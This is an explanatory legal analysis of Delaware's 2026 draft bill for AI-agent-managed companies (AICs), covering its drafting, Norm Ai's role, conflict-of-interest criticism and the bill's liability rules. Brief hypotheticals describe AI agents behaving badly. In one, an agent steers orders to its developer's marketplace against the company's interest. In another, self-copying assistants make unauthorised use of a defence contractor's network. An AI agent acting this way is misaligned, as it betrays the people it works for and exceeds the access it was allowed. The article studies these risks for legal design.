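# Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company: a legal form for businesses run by AI agents

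## What Delaware proposed, and the company law needed to follow it

In 2026, officials in the US state of Delaware proposed a type of business called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would have one owner, and an AI agent would manage it instead of a human. An AI agent here means software that acts towards goals set in advance without routine supervision. AICs could exist only within a 30-month test programme, under the supervision of a state committee.

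The proposal is still a draft bill, the 36-page *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) of the Delaware General Assembly, the state's legislature. The draft is dated June 2, 2026, and came out of a state committee on business uses of AI. The space for a sponsor's name is blank. No legislator had introduced the bill when Quinn (2026) described the plan on November 19 in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, and no newer version has surfaced since. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, in June that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. In late September, WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reported that this was expected in January. The draft is addressed to the 153rd General Assembly, which LegiScan's *Delaware Legislature* lists as the 2025–2026 one, so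 a bill introduced in January would go to the next General Assembly under a new heading. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because Delaware's constitution requires that majority for new taxes and licence fees, and every AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year. U.S. House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26 to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

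### What a company is in law

A legal entity is something other than a human being that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Suppose a woman opens a bakery without forming a company. The lease, the oven and the bank loan are hers, and a customer who falls ill from bad cream sues her. If she forms a company first, the company signs the lease, owns the oven and owes the bank, and the customer sues the company, even if she is its only owner and works every shift. An AIC would also be a legal entity. Section 81-203(b) of the draft bill makes it distinct from its owner, and § 81-204 lets it sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever its stated business requires.

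A company needs someone to act for it, and the law separates that job from ownership. Owners put in money, take the profits and choose, directly or indirectly, who will manage. Managers make the decisions and sign the contracts. The two groups barely overlap in a large listed company, although the owner of a bakery is usually also its manager.

The most common business forms in the United States are the corporation and the limited liability company (LLC). A corporation has shareholders, who elect a board of directors. The board oversees the business and appoints officers, such as a chief executive, to run it daily. Statutes set much of this structure, and in Delaware every director must be a human being. An LLC has members instead of shareholders. Their contract, called the operating agreement, sets most of the rules that statutes would set for a corporation, such as who manages the business,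 how the members split the profits, and what happens when a member leaves. Members can run the business themselves or appoint a manager, which may be another company. A corporation ordinarily pays tax on its profits and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends, while an LLC's members ordinarily report its profits directly on their own tax returns.

The AIC has a member, a manager and an operating agreement, all terms taken from the LLC. Unlike an LLC, it may have only one member (§ 81-401(a)), and its manager, whom the member designates, must be an AI agent (§ 81-102(15)).

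Limited liability, which both older forms provide, means that owners can lose only what they put into the company. If the bakery company owes $300,000 and has $80,000, its creditors share the $80,000 and the baker keeps her house. Without this rule, anyone who bought a single share in a railway would risk all their savings on the conduct of managers they had never met, and few people would buy. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or asking the baker for a personal guarantee, but a customer made ill by the cream had no chance to negotiate terms. The standing objection to limited liability is that it shifts part of the cost of accidents from owners to strangers.

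An AIC's owner would have a similar liability shield. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the proposal's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to take part. He compared forming an AIC to forming any LLC, which people do so that owners "are not automatically liable" for the business's debts.

Limited liability protects owners only as owners, and everyone remains liable for their own wrongs. If the baker knocks down a cyclist with the delivery van, she is personally liable, as an employee would be. The cyclist can usually sue the company as well. Software has no savings or insurance policy, so when an AI agent causes the harm, the victim has no driver to collect from, and compensation depends much more on how much money the company itself holds.

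Courts can also set limited liability aside and let a creditor collect from the owner, which is called piercing the corporate veil. They rarely do this, and the tests vary by state. Courts commonly ask whether the owner mixed the company's money with personal money or drained it when debts loomed, whether the company ever had enough capital for its business, and whether it kept its own books. Delaware's courts are among the more reluctant to pierce the veil. They normally require fraud or a comparable injustice in the use of the company itself, even if the company was underfunded or its owner dominated it.

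Owners' protection from their company's debts can extend far. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi alleged that the business's owner had split his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that these facts alone did not make the owner personally liable. For AICs, § 81-303 of the draft bill would write some of the conditions on this protection into statute, chiefly that the company have enough money for its business and debts.

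Every Delaware company names a registered agent so that anyone suing it has somewhere to deliver the papers. The registered agent is a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts court papers and official notices and passes them on, but has no say in the business. "Agent" here is the law's general term for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and has nothing to do with AI agents. The role would matter more for an AIC, whose own premises might have no people in them. Under § 81-109, an AIC's registered agent would need a Delaware office, open in business hours, with a human officer or manager generally present, and would have to serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs. It would forward papers both to the company and to a "member representative", a human appointed by the owner.

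### AI agents and the regulatory sandbox

An AI agent is software that can carry out a job as well as answer questions as a chatbot does. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, described the agent to Spotlight Delaware as the "doer". A shopkeeper, for example, might ask a chatbot how many candles to order and then place the order herself. An agent with access to the sales records, the supplier accounts and a payment card could detect that candles were running low, compare prices, place and pay for the order, and check the delivery note against the invoice, with nobody approving each step. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of this work AI can do. An agent named Luna makes the shop's decisions about stock, prices and daily operations, and hires its employees. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach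 writes in *Agents, Inc* that agents can also enter into contracts and carry out financial transactions.

The definition in § 81-102(2) of the draft bill covers software that perceives its surroundings, makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The word "routine" means that software can still qualify if a person occasionally steps in. The definition sets no requirements for how capable the software is or how its makers built it. Read literally, it could arguably cover an older program that trades shares by fixed rules.

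A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which approved firms test something new in a real market, under supervision and with some of the usual rules lifted. Britain's financial regulator made the idea popular in 2016 with a scheme for financial technology firms. CDO Magazine, a trade publication, described Delaware's version as temporarily relaxing certain regulatory barriers while keeping safeguards for consumers. Government Technology quoted Patrick Callahan, a member of the state's AI commission, calling it "a controlled environment for AI agents to be tested, observed and approved". A sandbox lets a legislature watch real transactions before it writes permanent rules, but people who deal with the firms in the meantime lose some of the protection that the lifted rules gave.

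Most sandboxes let an existing kind of company do something the rules would otherwise prevent, but Delaware's would also create a new kind of company. A firm admitted to the sandbox would have to form an AIC (§ 8007(a)(1)), and § 81-101(b) makes the whole chapter on AICs subject to the chapter on the sandbox. The draft bill would let an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty" (§ 8007(b)), which § 8001 defines to exclude individuals. On a literal reading, Luna's shop could not take part, since an AIC could sell candles to a hotel but not to a passer-by.

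### Running a company, owning one and being a legal person

The law distinguishes between running a company, owning one, and being a legal person, but press coverage has tended to blur the three when describing what an AI does or is. A hired chief executive may own none of the company they run, while a child can inherit all the shares and play no part in running it. The company itself is a legal person, which means it can own property and owe debts although it isn't human.

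Delaware's draft provides only for an AI agent to run a company, as the manager that conducts its business (§ 81-301(a)). Some headlines went further than the text. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, wrote that AI would set up the company too, "with only a single human needed". Under the draft, the future owner forms the AIC by signing and filing a certificate (§§ 81-111 and 81-201). The chapter on AICs would allow an individual to be the owner, but the sandbox chapter prevails over it and admits only entities organised under Delaware law (§§ 8001(8)c and 8005(b)(1)). During the test, the owner would therefore have to be another company or a similar body.

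This mismatch between the chapters has misled people close to the proposal. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that the member could be "a person or an entity". John Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the state's private partners on the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

Section 81-102(16) limits membership to individuals, defined in the draft bill as living human beings, and Delaware corporations, limited partnerships, statutory trusts and LLCs. An AI agent therefore cannot be a member, and § 81-201(a) bars one AIC from owning another. The business's assets would belong to the AIC, although WHYY reported that the agent "would be able to own assets, file lawsuits". Under § 81-702, "only the member" may sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, so the owner would apparently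 have to bring any suit over an unpaid invoice. That also seems to conflict with the statement by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed something closer to a company owned by an AI. It would need no human shareholder, owner or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, a short digest of Milei's *Financial Times* article. Delaware's draft keeps an owner, but that owner, called a member, may be an LLC, and the definition of a member contains no test of who owns or controls that LLC. Whether a human ultimately owned or controlled the company would depend on other law and on how closely the committee looked at each applicant.

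The idea that the AI becomes a legal person comes partly from the sponsors' own language. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez urged lawmakers to give an autonomous system "a recognizable legal identity", and the next day *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state wanted to give AI agents a legal identity of their own. One phrase in the draft bill also seems to support the idea. Section 81-102(22) defines "person" to include an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager".

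This is probably a drafting convenience that lets ordinary rules about what a "person" knows or signs apply when the manager is software. No clause lets the agent hold property or answer a lawsuit in its own name. Section 81-206 is strong evidence that the agent would not be a legal person, because the operating agreement binds the AI agent, the company and the member, but only the company and the member may enforce it. A legal person could ordinarily enforce an agreement to which it was a party. Delaware also bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding licences as nurses or physicians, under an act that took effect on April 23, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the state's AI laws.

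The difference matters to anyone with a claim. If the agent were the legal person, a supplier with an unpaid bill would have to sue software that might own nothing and that its maker might have withdrawn. Under the draft, the supplier sues the AIC, which must hold money that its owner put in. If the owner replaced the agent, the AIC would still owe the bill.

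## Who drafted and backed the proposal

The AIC grew out of a request for a study. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), or HJR 7, directed the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for technologies that use "agentic" AI, meaning AI agents. Five members introduced it on June 25, 2025. The House passed it 40 to 0 the next day, and all 21 senators voted for it on June 30, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). Governor Matt Meyer signed it on July 23.

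HJR 7 did not change the state's company law. It singled out corporate governance as a field where agents might be useful but might also raise legal and ethical problems. The Commission had until January 2, 2026, to send written findings and recommendations to the governor, legislative leaders and other offices, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025). Neither that summary nor the resolution's title mentions a new kind of company.

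Representative Krista Griffith, a Democrat who chairs the Commission, led sponsors from both parties. In the state's press release, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), she said the state had a responsibility to see AI developed in "ethical, transparent" ways. Senator Stephanie Hansen, also a Democrat and a Commission member, said the framework would put Delaware "ahead of other states" and let it test agentic AI in corporate governance. Senator Brian Pettyjohn, a Republican, said the framework would give businesses and researchers the tools to test new technology while protecting consumers. Representative Jeff Spiegelman, also a Republican, hoped success with AI would lead the state to try sandboxes in other regulated industries. Meyer called the programme a "space for visionaries and risk-takers".

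All five endorsed a sandbox more than ten months before the date on the draft bill, and none mentioned a company with an AI manager. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of support for the AIC itself. The fifth sponsor, Representative Cyndie Romer, later helped with the next stage of the work.

### The Commission and its subcommittee

The legislature created the AI Commission in 2024 to advise it on the technology. The commission's members serve without pay under the Delaware Code, and the provisions that govern it expire in July 2034. The commission took up HJR 7 two days after Meyer signed the resolution. Griffith said at that meeting that the framework could eventually serve "a variety of sectors" but that corporate governance would come first, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

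Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, whom Meyer had appointed that year, heads the department that registers Delaware's companies. She told the Commission that an agent might raise money or buy companies, but that it probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, and she asked whether Delaware should let an agent start one. Of the officials' public remarks from 2025, this question comes closest to the later proposal, although the draft bill has the owner form the company. She also told the meeting that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer".

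The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission set up a sandbox subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur. The Commission's published roster includes Romer, Kenneth Kelemen of the courts' Judicial Information Center, and Travis Laster, a vice chancellor, or judge, of the Court of Chancery. Under the proposal, which the Commission worked on, officials could ask Laster's court to dissolve an AIC, and he might hear such a case. His role in that work, if any, is not public.

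### The Secretary's working group and the draft bill

Patibanda-Sanchez also formed her own group. The main public record of the group is a sentence in the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), which Griffith sent to Meyer and the legislature on December 22. According to the report, the Secretary had updated the subcommittee at its latest meeting on the group's work on "a potential structure for a regulatory sandbox". The subcommittee planned to spend the coming weeks refining "those ideas into potential draft legislation".

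At least some of the ideas thus passed from the Secretary's group to the subcommittee, and the basic design may well have come from the group's members. The annual report does not name them, and no membership list has surfaced. No public record shows whether they included John Nay, anyone else from his company Norm Ai, or the bill's principal drafter.

In a July 2025 press release, the state promised comprehensive legislation by January 2026, but the draft bill did not come until June. The annual report, sent eleven days before HJR 7's deadline, contained one paragraph on the sandbox and no recommendations about it.

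The principal drafter, Zeberkiewicz, practises at Richards, Layton & Finger, a large corporate law firm in Wilmington, according to Spotlight Delaware. Practising lawyers have long drafted changes to Delaware's business statutes, mostly through committees of the state bar association. The word "principal" implies that others contributed, but nobody has published their names or said whether Zeberkiewicz was working for the state, for a client or as a volunteer. The first page of the Delaware General Assembly draft bears the file mark "DLS", which matches the initials of the Division of Legislative Services, the legislature's drafting office. Its staff therefore probably handled the text too, though the mark does not show how much they wrote.

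Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", but added that he did not believe a company would do it in the real world.

Callahan argued for acting soon. At a June meeting, he told the subcommittee that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong. The same month, Patibanda-Sanchez told the Commission that a successful test would put Delaware at the "cutting edge of technology", and she welcomed the fees that new companies would bring. She also hoped to move the AIC from the 30-month sandbox into the state's permanent law if agents proved beneficial.

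It is less clear whether any business asked for the plan. In July 2025 the state reported interest from "top tech firms on the West Coast", but named none, and encouraged companies to contact the Secretary's office. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency whose value is tied to ordinary money. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. HJR 7 was already nine months old by then, so Cuban's post cannot have started the project. In June, Spotlight Delaware could not determine whether a large company or lobbying group had requested the legislation.

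### Norm Ai's role

Norm Ai does not appear in the 2025 press release or in Spotlight Delaware's account of the draft. Its role became public on July 13, 2026, when *Fortune* published *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), which argued that a legal form would make AI agents easier to hold to account. By the next morning, *Fortune* had changed the headline to one that left out the company's name. The argument was the same, and the change may mean little because editors usually write headlines.

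In July 2023, Nay founded Norm Ai, a New York company that sells AI agents for legal and compliance work. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Vanguard Invest Funds in Compliance AI Startup* (2025) described agents that check content or actions against regulations and identify the risks. At Norm Law, an affiliated law firm, agents do much of the work under the supervision of senior attorneys. *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* (Dina, 2026) explained that Norm Law charges by outcome instead of by the hour.

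Norm Ai (2026) says companies in regulated industries increasingly use its agents, a newer product, to supervise other AI agents and check that they are "performing appropriately". An AIC's manager would be an AI agent with legal duties, monitored by a state committee. If AICs became common, many of them might want to buy this kind of supervision.

On July 7, six days before the *Fortune* article appeared, Norm Ai announced that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, and said part of the money would go towards its supervisory agents. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, led the round. LawNext's *Norm Ai hits unicorn status with $120M Series C* (2026) listed Blackstone, Bain Capital Ventures, Craft Ventures, Coatue, Vanguard, New York Life and TIAA as returning investors. The law firm Fenwick, a former president of Blackstone and a former chairman of the law firm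 Kirkland & Ellis also invested. Norm Ai has raised more than $260 million in total, and says its clients manage more than $30 trillion in assets.

Norm Ai's role in Delaware is harder to establish. In the article, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez placed "the framework for industry engagement with AICs" inside "a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai". Read literally, that covers how businesses would take part in the project, but not the writing of the statute, a full draft of which had existed for six weeks. They did not define the framework or list any other partners, though they ended by inviting companies that build agents to help develop it.

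Other descriptions gave Norm Ai a broader role. Its website introduced Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) as announcing its "partnership with the state of Delaware proposing the AIC". *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (The Next Web, 2026) said that Nay's firm had "helped design" the proposal. That may be true, but no published document shows that Norm Ai wrote or edited any part of the draft bill.

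The financial terms are also unknown. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. No contract or payment in either direction has become public. Quinn reported that under the draft bill, the state's Freedom of Information Act would not cover many records that businesses submit to regulators. But the bill is not law, so that exemption cannot be the reason for withholding the terms now.

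### The 2023 *Science* essay

Nay connects the AIC to *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an essay he published in *Science* in 2023 with Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. "Interspecific" means between species, and they used the word for a legal system in which software that no human directs would take part alongside people and ordinary companies. They argued that existing law was readier for this than many people believed. In Nay's later summary, the laws of several states do not clearly bar an AI agent from running a company "with no human at the helm".

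That is plausible because LLC statutes leave much to the operating agreement. An owner could write an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had earlier described an extreme version, in which the owner resigns and the company continues with no members. Whether that would work depends on the state, since under many statutes an LLC dissolves after some time without members.

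Gervais and Nay opposed a ban on developing powerful AI. They proposed giving AI systems a legal form, so that anyone with a grievance would have a defined entity to sue. They also wanted developers to build knowledge of the law into AI agents and to train other agents to check compliance, which is close to what Norm Ai now sells.

Both the draft bill and the essay put an AI agent in charge of a company that others can sue. The draft is more cautious about ownership. It requires every AIC to have a member, so Bayern's ownerless company could not be an AIC. The committee's power to choose which companies may take part further limits the freedom that Gervais and Nay saw in existing law.

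Nay wrote the essay and later partnered with the state, so the essay probably had some influence on the bill, but nobody involved has explained how the ideas reached it. The similarities do not prove that the drafters worked from the essay, because legal scholars had discussed companies run by software for years, and Patibanda-Sanchez was asking about agents and LLCs a year before she and Nay published together.

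### The conflict-of-interest criticism

The Next Web objected that the *Fortune* article was "not neutral reporting", because one of its authors would run the programme and the other's company had helped to design it. As Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the Sandbox Committee, which would decide which companies could take part, and she or someone she chose would run the programme day to day. She would therefore help to judge the results of an idea she had promoted in public.

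Officials often propose programmes they will later run, and she would not decide alone. The committee would also include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, outside lawyers and technologists, and the chair of the AI Commission, currently Griffith, who sponsored HJR 7. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice have had no visible part in promoting the AIC, so they look like the stronger check.

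Norm Ai's position is more troubling, because the company could profit from the rules it is helping to shape. If it or one of its customers applied to the sandbox, the Secretary would be ruling on an application in which a company she is partnered with had a stake. A state with little experience of AI agents has good reason to consult a company that builds them, but it could do that without letting the company lead the partnership. The *Fortune* article disclosed that Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee and that Nay was Norm Ai's chief executive, but not that Norm Ai sells agents for supervising other companies' agents.

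Neither the state nor Norm Ai appears to have answered this criticism in public. Patibanda-Sanchez has answered a different one, that the AIC would let owners escape responsibility. She told Bloomberg Law that the state was "not trying to shield liability" but was trying to define where it falls. In October, Representative Comer, who suspects that industry influenced the plan, asked Meyer for documents about it. They could show who sat in the Secretary's working group and on what terms Norm Ai is taking part.

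## The company and its AI manager

Chapter 81 of the draft bill covers the life of an AIC from formation to winding up. In a hypothetical example, a coffee wholesaler in Pennsylvania wants an AI agent to run a new business supplying hotels and restaurants in Delaware. During the test only a Delaware entity may own an AIC, so the wholesaler sets up a Delaware LLC called Harbor Holdings and applies through it. Once the Sandbox Committee approves the application, Harbor Holdings can form the AIC and become its member.

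### Forming the company

Harbor Holdings forms the company by signing a certificate of formation and filing it with the Secretary of State. Section 81-201 of the Delaware General Assembly draft allows only six items in the certificate: the AIC's name, the member's name, the address of the registered office, the registered agent's name and address, a declaration that an AI agent runs the business, and the statement of purpose. The signer affirms under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate (§ 81-111(e)). Anyone who loses money by relying on an inaccurate filing can recover damages from the signer, the AIC or the member, if that party knew of the inaccuracy (§ 81-112).

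The certificate becomes a public record, so a supplier could look up who owns the AIC, but not which software runs it, because the certificate does not name the agent or its developer. Chapter 81 would also let Harbor Holdings replace the agent without filing anything. The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC", and may not contain "trust" or "bank" (§ 81-106). Harbor Holdings calls its company Harbor Coffee AIC.

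The statement of purpose is the most important part of the certificate. Section 81-102(27) requires a "reasonably detailed description" of the nature, purpose and scope of the business. Harbor Coffee's statement is "buying roasted coffee and selling it to hotels and restaurants in Delaware". The requirement revives a practice from early American history, when businesses needed a charter from a state legislature. *Proposed Changes to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025) describes how narrowly those charters defined what each company could do. Most companies can now state their purpose as any lawful business. The drafters presumably wanted a narrower description so that officials could check an agent's conduct against it.

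Under § 81-204, an AIC may do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to its activities, but only within its statement of purpose. Harbor Coffee could rent a warehouse, hire drivers and borrow money, but it could not open a restaurant. If it did, the Sandbox Administrator could end the test, the Court of Chancery could dissolve the company, and Harbor Holdings could lose some of its protection from the company's debts. The member may amend the statement at any time (§ 81-202(a)), but each application to the committee covers a single innovation, so a restaurant would probably need new approval.

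Section 81-203 permits an AIC to pursue any lawful purpose, for profit or not, except banking as Delaware's corporation statute defines it. That definition covers taking deposits and issuing notes that circulate as money, but not ordinary lending. So an AIC could apparently make loans or sell insurance if it had the necessary licences or exemptions. Issuing a stablecoin might count as banking, though paying a supplier with one would not.

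### The operating agreement

Section 81-205(c) requires the operating agreement to summarise the "structure, abilities, and training" of the AI agent, but does not define any of those words. If Harbor Holdings rents a commercial model whose developer keeps the training secret, the company can summarise only what the developer has published.

The member may change the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct, so the member has a reason to keep the summary vague. "A large language model with email and purchasing tools" would still be correct after almost any upgrade. A precise summary would tell officials more when they asked to see it, but it might become wrong if the developer updated the model on its own servers.

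The draft bill also leaves unclear how far the operating agreement may restrain the agent. Suppose Harbor Holdings wants a person to approve every purchase above $10,000. Section 81-301(b) requires the manager to comply with the operating agreement, so a spending limit looks valid. But the agreement may not vary the rule that the manager conducts the business, and an AI agent by definition works "without routine human supervision". Requiring approval for a few large purchases probably fits that definition. If a person had to approve every order, the company would arguably no longer have an AI agent as its manager.

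### Management by the agent

Section 81-301(a) makes the manager "an agent of the AIC" in the legal sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a legal agent need not be human, since a company can be one, but that the law has not yet given any AI legal personhood. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, therefore treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The draft bill would change this for AICs by making the software an agent by statute.

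A human agent owes loyalty to the person or company it acts for. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with an agent. For instance, an AI agent might steer Harbor Coffee's orders to an online marketplace run by the agent's developer. The draft bill imposes duties of loyalty and care on the member (§ 81-405) but does not expressly impose them on the manager. Section 81-105 lets general legal principles fill gaps, so the manager might still owe the duties of an ordinary agent. Even then, the company could not recover anything from the software if it breached those duties.

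The manager must also document "any action" it takes in a signed record (§ 81-301(c)), which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe as a log of the AIC's activities. The duty is broad, because an "action" might be a contract or each of the thousand price checks that preceded it. Yet the draft sets no deadline for making the record, does not list what it must contain, and sets no specific penalty for failing to make it. The record may also be inaccurate, because an agent that misreads an invoice will repeat the mistake in the record it signs.

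*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Every act of an A-corp would have to carry a secure digital certificate, and without one the act would not legally count as the corporation's. The A-corp's AI manager could give other AI systems limited permission to use the certificate. In an AIC, the signed record documents an action, but nothing in the draft makes the action's validity depend on it. The AIC rule protects a supplier better if the agent fails to record an order, while the A-corp certificate would make it easier to establish whether an AI system had acted for the company.

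It can be hard to establish which AI agent authorised an action. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home user whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up a slow internet connection. Months later, nobody can work out which of them authorised an illegal use of a defence contractor's network. The draft bill refers to "the AI agent" in the singular and has no rule for telling an agent from its copies or helpers. If Harbor Coffee's manager handed the ordering to six cheaper models, it would be unclear whether they were parts of the manager or its tools, and whether their actions needed their own signed records.

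When an AIC has no manager, the member must run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days (§ 81-301(d)). If the company goes 30 consecutive days without an agent, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. These rules work well enough if Harbor Holdings dismisses its agent or the developer withdraws the model. They are less clear about whether a company "lacks" a manager during a six-hour outage or when a hacker has taken control of the software. Harbor Holdings may have no staff, in which case the Pennsylvania wholesaler would have to lend it people to sell the coffee.

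### What the member controls

The member stays out of the daily business while an agent is in place, but it controls who manages the company and whether the company continues.

| Power of the member | Section | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and replace the manager | 81-102(15), 81-301(d) | A vacancy may last only 30 days |
| Alter the agent | 81-205(c) | The summary in the operating agreement must stay correct |
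| Change the statement of purpose | 81-202(a) | The committee's approval covers only the innovation in the application |
| Take money out of the company | 81-406, 81-407 | The company must keep enough capital |
| Sue in the company's name | 81-702 | None in that section |
| Read any of the company's records | 81-705(a) | None in that section |
| Sell the company | 81-502 | The buyer must qualify as a member and take all of it |
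| Dissolve the company | 81-601(a)(2) | Creditors come before the owner |

The member's right to dismiss the agent is implied by the definition of the manager as the agent that the member "has designated", but no clause grants it expressly. Under § 81-406, either the member or the agent can decide to send money to the owner.

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file and defend lawsuits. Under the draft, an agent could manage the company's defence, although a licensed lawyer would still have to appear in court. But only the member could file a suit for the company, which also makes the member's own duties harder to enforce. Harbor Holdings owes Harbor Coffee loyalty and care, but if it carelessly chose an unfit agent, only Harbor Holdings could sue on Harbor Coffee's behalf. A later owner could bring the claim, and perhaps a court-appointed receiver could too. Creditors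 can make the member pay in capital that it owes, but they have no general right to enforce its duty of care.

If Harbor Holdings enters bankruptcy, it automatically stops being the member (§ 81-401(c)), and an AIC without a member dissolves. The coffee business might therefore have to close even if it is profitable. Harbor Holdings would also struggle to borrow against its stake, because the draft treats a pledge as a transfer and voids any transfer that does not give the whole interest to a new, qualified member.

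Humans would hold these powers only through the member, and nothing in chapter 81 stops an entity that serves as the member from using software to make its decisions. On the owner's side, the chapter reserves only one role for a living person, the member representative, who has no stated duty to watch the agent.

### What an AI agent knows and intends

Many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. A seller who knowingly makes a false statement may commit fraud, while one who makes an honest mistake usually faces a milder claim. Courts attribute the knowledge and intentions of an ordinary company's managers to the company. A company managed by software could argue that nobody knew or intended anything.

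Section 81-103 tries to block that defence with two presumptions. Under subsection (e), the law would presume that both the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. Under subsection (f), it would presume that the agent intended its own acts, any act it directed another person to take, and any consequences that "an ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably foresee.

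Harbor Coffee could try to rebut either presumption, but it would be difficult. Under Delaware's evidence rule for civil cases, *Del. R. Evid. 301*, the party facing a presumption must prove that the presumed fact is probably untrue, unless a statute provides otherwise. The committee behind the rule rejected the federal version, which requires that party only to produce some contrary evidence. Putting the burden on the company makes sense here because it holds the agent's records and can test the software, while a customer usually has access to neither.

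The presumption of knowledge works well in a simple case. Suppose Harbor Coffee's agent tells a hotel that some beans are certified organic, although an email in its files shows that the certificate has lapsed. A language model can make this mistake just by producing a plausible sentence. The company could not defend itself by pointing out that no human had read the email.

The presumption is much harder to apply to what a language model absorbed in training, which may include millions of scientific papers, court rulings and product warnings. Suppose one obscure paper reported that the lining of a certain coffee bag releases a harmful chemical when hot. The agent buys coffee in those bags, stores it in a hot warehouse, and several hotel guests fall ill. If the paper was in the training data, did Harbor Coffee know of the danger?

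The draft bill's words "can derive" might well cover a danger described in the model's training data. But a model does not store that data as documents it can look up, and what it produces can depend on the prompt. It might mention the danger when someone asks about the lining by name, yet never mention it in a thousand ordinary coffee orders. The bill sets no limit on how much prompting, time or computing power a derivation may take, and the fact need not relate to the agent's task. A more capable agent is also a greater legal risk in one respect, because it can derive more facts and its company would presumptively know them all.

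A claimant would first have to show that the agent could derive the fact, perhaps by questioning the same version of the model, though the questions might give away part of the answer. Harbor Coffee could respond by running the original order a hundred times and showing that the lining never came up. The value of that evidence depends on what it means for software to know something, which the draft does not define. The hundred runs are good evidence if knowledge means that the agent had the fact available while making the decision, but no experiment of this kind could rebut the presumption if an agent knows everything it can derive.

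The narrower reading is better. Elsewhere in the same section, the drafters wrote that outsiders are "deemed" to know certain facts, the usual wording for a rule that no evidence can overturn. They wrote "presumed" for the agent, so they probably expected companies to be able to rebut the presumption. Even so, a company could spend heavily on experts to show what its agent did not know.

Subsection (f) sets a different test for intent, based on what a prudent human would foresee. Hardly anyone would expect a bag lining to poison hotel guests, so the law would not presume that the agent intended their illness, even if it presumed that the agent knew of the danger. The test could produce a stranger result in common accidents, such as when the agent schedules a driver for sixteen hours and the driver falls asleep and hits a cyclist. A prudent person could foresee that crash, so the draft would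 presume that the agent intended it. A human dispatcher who drew up the same schedule would ordinarily face a claim of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

The stronger accusation might not help the cyclist. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured person expected or intended, so an insurer could cite the presumption to refuse payment. But Harbor Coffee could try to show that the agent was only pursuing punctual deliveries, and a court might refuse to apply the presumption to an insurance contract. The draft does not address this problem.

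The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, described AI systems in 2024 as "risky agents without intentions" and favoured holding them to objective standards. Under these, the law either ascribes an intention to the software or judges its conduct by what would have been reasonable. Courts then do not have to debate in every lawsuit whether software has a mind. The law could hold the coffee company responsible for a dangerous schedule without presuming that anyone meant to injure the cyclist.

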